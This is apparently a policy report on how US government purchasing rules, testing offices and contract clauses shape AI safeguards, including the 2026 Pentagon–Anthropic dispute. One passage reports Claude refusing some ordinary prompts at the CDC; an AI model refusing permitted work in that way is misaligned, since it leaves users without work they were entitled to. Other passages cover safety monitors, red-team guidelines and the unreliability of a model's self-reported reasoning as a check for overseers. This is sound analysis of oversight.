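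The accuracy figure needs some caution because it came from the developer and because almost all real conversations have nothing to do with building weapons. As with alcohol sensors, even a low rate of false alarms could then produce more wrong alerts than right ones. The harm from a wrong alert depends on whether the company blocks the user or only has someone review the alert.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could build similar classifiers, but this did not require them to do so. A company that runs its own chatbot can use a classifier to check every conversation, but a company that releases a model for download cannot make people run a classifier with it.

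DARPA has also relied on companies to spread its work. Turek said the commercial route is sometimes the most efficient way to get technology into the Pentagon, because a company with other customers can pay for upkeep. After passing earlier algorithms to the CDAO's predecessor for assessment, DARPA publicly released some of its software for detecting faked images and video to encourage commercial products. Turek also said Amazon had taken up formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving software correct that DARPA had demonstrated in earlier programmes. Amazon could use them in its own cloud services without waiting for a government order.

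### Separate versions for government

A safeguard may not spread between the commercial and government versions of the same company's model. In January 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies can run inside their own Microsoft cloud systems. This gives them more control over sensitive data, but a hospital using ordinary ChatGPT doesn't get that control. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said they refuse less often when working with classified material.

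There are good reasons for the government version of a model to refuse fewer requests than the public one. A model that will not discuss secret documents, for example, is useless to an analyst whose job is to read them. But the difference means that tests of the public model's refusals do not fully apply to the government version, so an agency needs to test the version it will use.

The Pentagon has since begun buying AI from several suppliers. Its GenAI.mil service started with Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified work, and officials planned to add models at every classification level, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies to put their AI on classified networks. It left out Anthropic, the first company to deploy its models on those networks, after a dispute over how the military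 could use them, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

Using several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them, but protection will be uneven unless every contract requires the same safeguards. If only one company has a particular safeguard, the Pentagon loses that safeguard when it drops the company. A common requirement would apply to whichever company held the contract.

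### What the testing offices can demand

DOT&E can influence what the services must prove about their weapons, though it does not buy them. It oversees the design of test plans and reports shortcomings to Congress. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* quotes William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, calling the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly.

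In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to drop functions that the law did not require or that he considered redundant. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, and the military services still have their own testers. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which responded to concern in Congress about the effects, found that the losses limited the depth and breadth of DOT&E's weapons oversight. The end of work on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

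Oversight is most limited on the "middle tier", a faster purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its work there. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active projects, or 14 percent (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). DOT&E staff told GAO they worried the services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to oversee such projects.

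DOT&E has updated a manual to cover unexpected behaviour in AI systems, a change it called a "major shift" in testing. But the manual helps only if the office has enough staff to apply it and the system is on the office's list. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that the Pentagon had awarded contracts to four leading AI developers too quickly for proper testing and risk assessment. She accepted that some experimental projects might not need such checks, but the Pentagon had said these models would address critical national security problems.

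The CDAO has the main responsibility for Responsible AI across the Pentagon, but it had filled only three of ten authorised posts for this work by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). GAO recommended that it address the shortage and define roles in the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI. Expertise is short elsewhere too. DARPA (2025) stated in a presentation that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, the specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

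In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon said its existing programmes would continue, so JATIC may be unaffected. But *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office removed details of its structure and priorities from its website, and that spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

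DOT&E had taken down all its public reports by August, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Two members of Congress demanded an explanation. The reports were one of the few places where outsiders might have learned whether the Pentagon had tested a fielded AI system against the kinds of attack that GARD studied.

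## What government AI purchasing rules require of sellers

A test such as Armory binds an AI company only if a buyer writes it into a contract. Since 2024 the White House has sent federal agencies five memos about using and buying AI. In October 2026 GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, introduced a standard contract clause for language models. The clause sets out detailed protections for the government's own data. People affected by the government's use of AI are protected mostly by rules that bind agencies rather than sellers.

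### From a memo to a contract

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that sorts disability claims and sets aside those that look ineligible. The table tracks one safeguard, a limit on how many eligible people the software may wrongly screen out.

| Step | What happens | Effect on the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Policy memo | The White House tells agencies to test AI that affects access to benefits | None directly |
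| Agency plan | The agency decides that its claims software is covered and who will test it | None directly |
| Solicitation | The agency asks for software that screens out at most 2 percent of eligible claimants | A company that cannot meet the limit may lose the bid |
| Contract clause | The signed contract repeats the limit | The limit is now binding |
| Acceptance test | The agency runs 1,000 past claims that it knows were eligible, and the software screens out 35 | The seller has failed |
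| Remedy | The agency demands a repair, withholds payment or ends the contract | The seller bears a cost |

The safeguard binds the seller once it is in a signed contract. A White House memo instructs agencies, so a company cannot break it. If the agency leaves the 2 percent limit out of the contract, the memo may still forbid the agency to use the software, but the agency may have to pay for it anyway. A vague clause that asks only for "accurate" software causes similar trouble, because the seller can argue that 96.5 percent is accurate.

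### Five memos in two years

The memos come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president.

| Memo | Subject | What agencies must get from sellers |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-10, March 2024 | Using AI that affects people's rights or safety | Little directly |
| M-24-18, autumn 2024 | Buying AI | Documentation, access for testing and reports of serious incidents |
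| M-25-21, April 2025 | Using "high-impact" AI | Little directly |
| M-25-22, April 2025 | Buying AI | Rights to monitor the system, and terms consistent with the high-impact practices |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Buying "unbiased" language models | Documents on the model and its acceptable uses, and a way for users to report bad answers |

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), a 2024 memo from the Biden administration's Office of Management and Budget, set minimum practices for AI that affected the public's rights or safety. A second 2024 memo, M-24-18, set contract terms for buying AI. The Trump administration replaced both memos in April 2025, when the contract terms had been in effect for only a few weeks, too short a time to show whether they worked.

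The new administration kept much of the framework, including the requirements for testing, impact assessments and waivers, but merged the earlier risk levels into a single high-impact category, according to ML Strategies (2025). M-24-10 had also required agencies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. M-25-21 contains neither requirement, although it still calls for human review and appeals. Someone who does not know that software screened out their claim will find it harder to appeal on that ground.

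The buying memo, M-25-22, is the most likely to change a contract. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that contracts must let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks, and must comply with the minimum practices for high-impact AI. The memo encourages agencies, but does not require them, to make sellers regularly do their own assessments.

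The December 2025 memo comes closest to specifying how a model should behave. It carries out a July 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which call for truthful answers and ideological neutrality. A model could satisfy both principles and still be easy to trick or unsafe to connect to an agency's email.

### The minimum practices for high-impact AI

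AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes decisions about housing, credit, jobs, benefits and health. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets seven practices for such AI and makes the agency responsible for all of them. The table adds what an agency would probably need from the seller to carry them out.

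| Agency's duty | Likely need from the seller |
|---|---|
| Test the system before using it | Access for test questions, or results on data the agency supplies |
| Complete an impact assessment | A summary of the training data and known limits |
| Monitor the system in use | Notice when the model changes |
| Train the people who operate it | Clear instructions |
| Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | A way to stop or override the system |
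| Offer human review and appeals | Records of how the system handled each case |
| Take feedback from users and the public | Someone who will act on it |

The agency can do some of this without much help from the seller. OMB expects many agencies to have no access to a model's code or data, and lets them test the model by asking it questions and observing the answers. But an agency cannot add a stop button or a record of past decisions to a product that lacks them. If the contract does not require these features, the agency still has its duty, but the seller has no obligation to help meet it.

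The impact assessment resembles how the armed forces accept the risk of a known hazard. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and comments on it. A named official must receive those comments before signing to accept the remaining risk, but the reviewer cannot block the system, and nobody outside the agency has to agree.

### Waivers and other ways out

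An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system but may not delegate the decision. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct essential agency work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. Cost alone is not a listed reason for a waiver, although it was one for exceptions to the C2 computer-security policy. Chief AI Officers are also supposed to promote AI in their agencies, so the official who grants a waiver has a reason to want the project to go ahead.

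Agencies can often avoid the practices without a waiver. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in "scale and duration", but OMB sets no maximum for either. The Chief AI Officer has to certify each pilot, and people should be able to opt out when possible.

An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact. The benefits agency could argue that its staff make the final decision and the software only sorts the files. OMB partly addressed this argument by stating that a use can be high-impact even when a human oversees it. But the agency still has to judge whether the software's output is a "principal basis" for the decision, and staff with hundreds of files to read may rarely reopen one that the software has set aside. If the use is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact cases, the agency must document its decision that the use is not high-impact and publish a summary.

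The memo does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, and the minimum practices do not apply to intelligence agencies. So the memo leaves out many of the military systems that DARPA's safeguards were designed for.

### What audits show about compliance

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the practices, and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many agencies complied. OMB receives a report of every waiver and could publish a total, but its memo requires only that each agency post its own summaries. The Defense Department does not have to submit a list of its AI uses.

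Some agencies have been slow to publish basic information. The Small Business Administration released its first public list of AI uses in March 2026, according to FedScoop. A 2022 law had required one every year. GAO found that the agency was "not consistently" following the reporting requirements. This is one agency, and a list would not prove that it had tested anything. But without a list, the public cannot know which systems should have a test or a waiver.

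OMB was slow as well. GAO had earlier recommended that it issue the guidance on acquiring and using AI that federal law required.

Agencies are also failing to learn from each other's contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* explains that key agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, which made it harder to reuse good contract terms and improve testing. M-25-22 had called for GSA to run a shared online collection of tools and resources. GAO recommended that the Department of Veterans Affairs require its officials to contribute lessons, including effective contract clauses, and lists the recommendation as open.

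Sharing contract language matters more for safeguards than for ordinary terms. Contracting officers know how to write a delivery date, but few have written a limit on wrongly rejected claims. If one agency works out a good limit and does not share it, the next agency may require only that the system be "accurate".

### GSA's clause on data in language models

GSA's clause has the number 552.239-7001 and gives agencies standard wording for some of these terms. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) published the draft for comment on 17 June, after companies had objected to a broader version in March. The draft applied whenever a language model processed government data under a GSA contract. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, set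 out its main duties:

- The government owns what its staff enter into the model and what the model produces.
- The seller may not use this data to train or improve its models, or to plan its marketing, sales or strategy.
- The seller must keep the data separate from other customers' data, limit which people can see it, and delete it securely when the contract ends.
- The seller must report a security incident within 72 hours, send daily updates and keep its logs for 90 days.
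- The model must be able to summarise its reasoning from input to output, in a record that the government can audit.

The data requirements are easy to understand and fairly easy to audit. The requirement to summarise reasoning is weaker than it looks, because a language model's account of its own reasoning may be untrue.

The June draft's duties also passed down from the company that signed the contract to developers, operators, integrators and service providers who might have no contract with the government, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Some might not even know they were supporting federal work. A small consultancy that uses a large developer's model would have had to answer for that developer's conduct, with little power to influence it.

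GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics and that their complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia argued that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA issued a final version at the end of September. The table compares it with the June version. Details of the June version come from Pullin and colleagues, and those of the final version come from *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

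| | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A language model processes government data, even inside a contractor's own office | The government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles its data |
| Word processors and similar tools | Exempt if they are common commercial products | Covered if the language model is a material feature |
| Other companies covered | Four types of company in the supply chain | Subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data |
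| Neutrality and truthfulness | The seller must "ensure" that the model follows the unbiased AI principles | The seller must use "reasonable efforts" to make it accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Seller's share of the cost of removing a system | Up to a percentage that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25 percent of the affected order |

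The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its published regulations before formally changing them. New contracts must include the clause where it applies. For existing contracts, GSA (2026) generally leaves the decision to the contracting officer. GSA also scheduled the clause for a 6 November update of its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order. That update would extend the clause to many existing sellers at once. Formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comments, but GSA has not announced a date. Until then, GSA can withdraw the clause much more easily than it could a regulation.

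### What happens when a seller breaks it

A seller that commits a material violation must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours. The government can suspend use of the model at any time, even if no one has broken the clause. Before ending the contract for cause, the June draft required the government to give the seller written notice and a chance to fix the problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). After such a termination, the seller may owe part of the cost of removing the system. The 25 percent limit would cap that amount at $500,000 on a $2 million order.

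Losing the contract would probably hurt a large developer more than the payment would. A small reseller might fear the payment too, especially if the fault lay in a model it could not inspect.

The government may also run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The June draft let it do so without warning and keep its benchmarks secret unless it took action against a seller for bias. A car regulator could not test products this way, as the court ruling against the early air bag rule showed. A buyer has more freedom than a regulator because it can choose what to buy. Secret tests are also useful for AI because a developer cannot train its model on questions it has not seen. But they give a seller little help in designing a safer product, since it does not know what result the government wants.

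The clause protects safeguards in the model mainly by requiring the seller to report, within seven days, any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural limits, or makes its output more biased or less truthful. This could be useful to the benefits agency, which would otherwise learn about a worse model from wrongly rejected claimants. But the clause sets no minimum standard, so a seller can supply a model with weak guardrails, or weaken them later as long as it reports the change.

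Some commenters on the drafts were relieved that GSA had cut back the neutrality language. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. A seller would have the same difficulty because it has no agreed way to check whether an answer is ideological, whereas it can check whether it has deleted a file.

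### Why the government's data gets more protection

The simplest explanation is that the government bears the loss when its data leaks, and the official who writes the clause works for the government. A disability claimant is affected by the product but has no part in the negotiation. Campaign groups commented on the GSA drafts and appear to have helped narrow the neutrality terms, but they are not parties to the contracts and so cannot refuse to sign them.

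Data duties also suit a standard clause because every agency can use the same ban on training with its data, whether its staff use a model to write speeches or to sort claims. Harm to third parties depends on the use, so GSA could not have set one numerical limit for every tool. A 2 percent limit on wrongly rejected claims would not apply to a speechwriting tool, and a tool that helps doctors may need a much stricter limit.

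Sellers were also already doing much of what the clause requires on data. Businesses worry about their secrets as much as agencies do, and leading AI developers already promise business customers not to train on their data by default. The clause requires more, particularly in reporting and record-keeping, but it builds on a promise that sellers make anyway. C2 computer security spread for much the same reason.

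One can reasonably argue that agencies, not developers, should be responsible for protecting third parties. An agency decides whether to use a model for speeches or for claims, knows the law on eligibility, and can hear appeals. Holding developers responsible for every use could make them refuse government work or charge a great deal for it. This argument is strongest for general chatbots and weaker for software built for a particular decision, because the seller then knows who could be harmed and has often chosen the data and the cutoff.

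A standard clause could still require each agency to fill in the missing number, with blanks for the people affected, the error that matters most to them, the highest acceptable rate of that error and the test used to measure it. GSA would not need to know the answers, and an agency that left a blank would have to explain why. Filling in the blanks would take officials time, and some would write in whatever figure the seller suggested. But the agency's general duty to test would become a specific contract term that the seller had agreed to.

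### Model clauses in Europe and disclosure in California

The European Union's model contract clauses for AI do much more for third parties. They grew out of terms the city of Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the first EU version in 2023 and revised it in 2025. There is one set of clauses for high-risk AI and a lighter set for all other AI.

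The high-risk version of the clauses follows the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The supplier must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It must also help the public body explain to an affected person, such as a claimant the software screened out, how the system contributed to a decision. Public buyers can use the clauses to require these things by contract before the Act's own duties for high-risk systems apply.

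The clauses are voluntary and become binding only when a buyer attaches them to a contract and the supplier signs. They do not cover acceptance, payment or liability, so the buyer has to write its own acceptance test and remedy elsewhere in the contract. There appears to be no public count of how many contracts contain them, or any study of whether suppliers changed their products as a result.

California relies more on disclosure. Under its 2024 guidelines, bidders must report whether they plan to supply generative AI or use it in a way that materially affects the work. They describe it on a standard form, and the state can add special terms or reject a bid that seems too risky. State departments must assess the risk before they buy. The rules bind bidders because the state puts them in its solicitations, and a company that fails to report can lose the contract. The rules do not set a general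 safety standard for models.

A 2023 California law ordered an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state government. In 2025 the state's technology department reported that none of the nearly 200 agencies it asked used one, even though the prison system was using computer-generated scores of how likely inmates were to reoffend. The answers probably depended on how each agency interpreted "high-risk", and the federal rules have the same weakness. An inventory based on agencies' own classifications can miss the systems that most need a safeguard.

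The European clauses best describe what a seller could be asked to do for third parties, while California's rules and the GSA clause have more force in actual purchases. No good published evidence shows how any of the three has affected products.

### Whether the government is a large enough customer

Supporters of purchasing rules often argue that the government buys so much that companies will improve their products for everyone. The federal government is a large buyer of technology, but its spending on AI is harder to establish, partly because agencies often get AI as part of other software. OMB told Chief AI Officers to support efforts to track AI spending, which suggests that many agencies could not yet give a reliable figure.

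In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so if the Pentagon had spent the full amount with OpenAI in one year, it would have supplied about 1.5 percent of the company's revenue. That is small, though about fifty times the share of the car market in GSA's 1968 order. The share could be higher, because the calculation leaves out other agencies' orders, or lower, because $200 million was a ceiling and OpenAI's revenue has since grown.

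Suppose the government asked for a change that the company would have to make in its main model. Other customers would be paying about $12.8 billion. If profit margins were the same on all sales, the company would lose money by agreeing if the change drove away more than about 1.6 percent of that other business:

$200 million ÷ $12.8 billion ≈ 1.6 percent

A safeguard that other customers liked or did not notice would easily pass this test, but one that made the model refuse many more legitimate requests might not. The company could also build a separate version for the government, as several developers have done, and leave its main product unchanged. Government demand is therefore most likely to change commercial models when a safeguard costs the company little, or when keeping two versions would cost more than changing one.

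Recent deals suggest that the government has used its buying power mainly to lower prices. In 2025, several developers offered agencies their chatbots for a dollar or less. In October 2026, GSA announced an agreement that gives agencies 40 percent off their usage of Anthropic's Claude models, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Without a minimum, the seller cannot count on a set amount of revenue, which makes the fixed cost of a new safeguard harder to justify.

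The discounts can also support the opposite view, that the government has more influence over sellers than its share of their revenue suggests. Companies that sell to the government almost for free must want something besides immediate revenue, such as prestige, experience with sensitive work or millions of employees who get used to their products. A developer might accept a fairly demanding safeguard to keep these benefits, though nobody has shown how much influence this adds.

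Governments also have more influence over some companies than others. Palantir, which sells data and AI software, gets a large part of its revenue from governments and could not give up those sales as easily as a developer with hundreds of millions of private users. Yet it asked GSA to withdraw the clause altogether. Depending on government sales evidently does not make a company welcome new requirements, and may give it more reason to oppose them before they become binding.

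The changes GSA made between June and September show that sellers also influence the government's terms. The revised clause applies in fewer situations, places fewer duties on sellers' suppliers and has softer wording on neutrality. Many of these changes also made the clause clearer, so they are not simply evidence that GSA was in a weak position. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still warned that parts of the final version could keep technology companies out of the government market. GSA has to take such warnings seriously because sellers can choose not to bid. In 1968, it received only one bid for its sedans.

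Private buyers could extend the clause's reach by copying it. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that companies renewing contracts with AI suppliers borrow the clause's structure, which combines advance notice of a model change, access to the replacement, and tests that the buyer runs itself. Zava does not assume that a private company would have GSA's bargaining power, and one blogger's advice is not evidence that any company has followed it. Still, GSA's car standards spread beyond its own fleet in roughly this way, when regulators adapted them for every new car.

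## When the buyer wants the developer's safeguards removed

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to give up two safeguards on Claude, an AI model the military was already using. Anthropic's usage policy barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. In March the General Services Administration proposed similar terms for AI contracts across the government, but it dropped them in June.

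### The two limits

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. By January 2026, Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but had never allowed its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

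According to the court, both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built the limits into its models. The court's account is probably more reliable for Claude Gov because the government did not dispute it, but the model's training may still have led it to decline some requests.

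The Pentagon had trusted Anthropic despite the limits. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, one of its four large AI agreements. But a developer's safeguards can get in the way of work that nobody objects to. The government's lawyers pointed to one such problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

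### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

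Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointing out that one threat treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

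On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

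Civilian agencies complied within days. GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI service, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear-risk classifier, sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether the orders affected the classifier.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

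The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, as A&O Shearman explains. The table also draws on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 provision on defence purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
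| Other measures at issue | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | None |
| Early decision | March: suspended the measures | April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main decision | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |

The California court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

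The Washington court gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the Pentagon considered necessary, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, and that Congress had been concerned with other threats. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

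For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Civilian agencies can buy it, and in October 2026 GSA expanded its August 2025 agreement with Anthropic.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic in court would not put the two limits back into the Pentagon's contracts, because the lawsuits are about how far the government may punish a seller for refusing its terms. The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals judges that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

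### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

The exact terms of these deals are hard to establish. The Intercept sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". The documents include a contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but as of September the government had not released the other companies' equivalents. The Intercept also reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI that would rarely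 refuse requests.

Hegseth's January order covered every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the companies that joined the Pentagon's classified networks in May presumably accepted "any lawful use". Developers may still be able to keep some technical safeguards under those terms, since OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called this layer "safety theater", but an angry memo from a rival is poor evidence of how well it works.

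More than 100 Google workers asked for restrictions on Gemini similar to Anthropic's, according to Fortune. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

### GSA's draft clause of March 2026

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March and planned to add it to all existing and new contracts in its Multiple Award Schedule, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also bar the system from refusing to produce output or carry out an analysis because of the seller's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any conflicting terms of the seller or the developer.

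Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) linked the clause's timing to the break with Anthropic. The dispute may have influenced the wording, but the clause is dated February 2026, so GSA had probably started writing it before the break. Hegseth's order had already set a precedent in January.

An exception to the ban on refusals meant that a seller did not have to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The table applies the draft to the layers of a typical product. The rows on system instructions and filters are an interpretation, because GSA did not mention either.

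| Layer | How it limits use | Likely effect of the March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms and usage policy | They forbid a use on paper | The clause overrides them |
| System instructions (standing text that the model receives before a user's question) | They tell the model to decline certain requests | The seller removes any that enforce its own policies |
| Filters | They block a prompt or an answer | The seller turns off any that enforce its own policies |
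| Trained model | It has learned to decline certain requests | The seller does not have to retrain it |

Under the draft, a filter required by law could have stayed, because it would not be discretionary. An agency that wanted to keep a limit could also have agreed on different licence terms with the seller for a particular order. For a product like Claude Gov, the draft would have overridden both disputed limits, since they existed only in the contract.

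The exception for trained models might have backfired by giving a developer determined to keep a limit a reason to train it into the model, where the buyer would find it harder to detect or remove.

GSA dropped both the licence and the ban on refusals in June. Pullin and colleagues report that the new licence covered only the purposes and work defined in the contract, and only the commercially available features needed for them. Their law firm had flagged both of the dropped terms as among the biggest practical problems for companies whose products have built-in guardrails. According to the Wiley alert *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA said it had revised the draft in response to comments and concerns, which PilieroMazza describes as being about scope, applicability and feasibility. GSA does not seem to have given a specific reason for dropping these two terms.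 Its revision did not change Hegseth's separate order for Pentagon contracts.

### The government's case

The government argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to CGTN (2026). Voters who dislike how the Pentagon uses AI can vote against the president's party, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic.

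Anthropic can reply that declining to sell a product for a particular use is different from commanding troops. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

This reply is weaker when the buyer cannot switch quickly. Anthropic was the first leading developer on the government's classified networks. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in June. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete, about seven months after the break. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying Claude during the move, but a less cooperative company could have done real damage.

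The Pentagon also feared that a supplier could halt an operation. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a fight. Evidence in court showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and that a deployed model does not change by itself. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.

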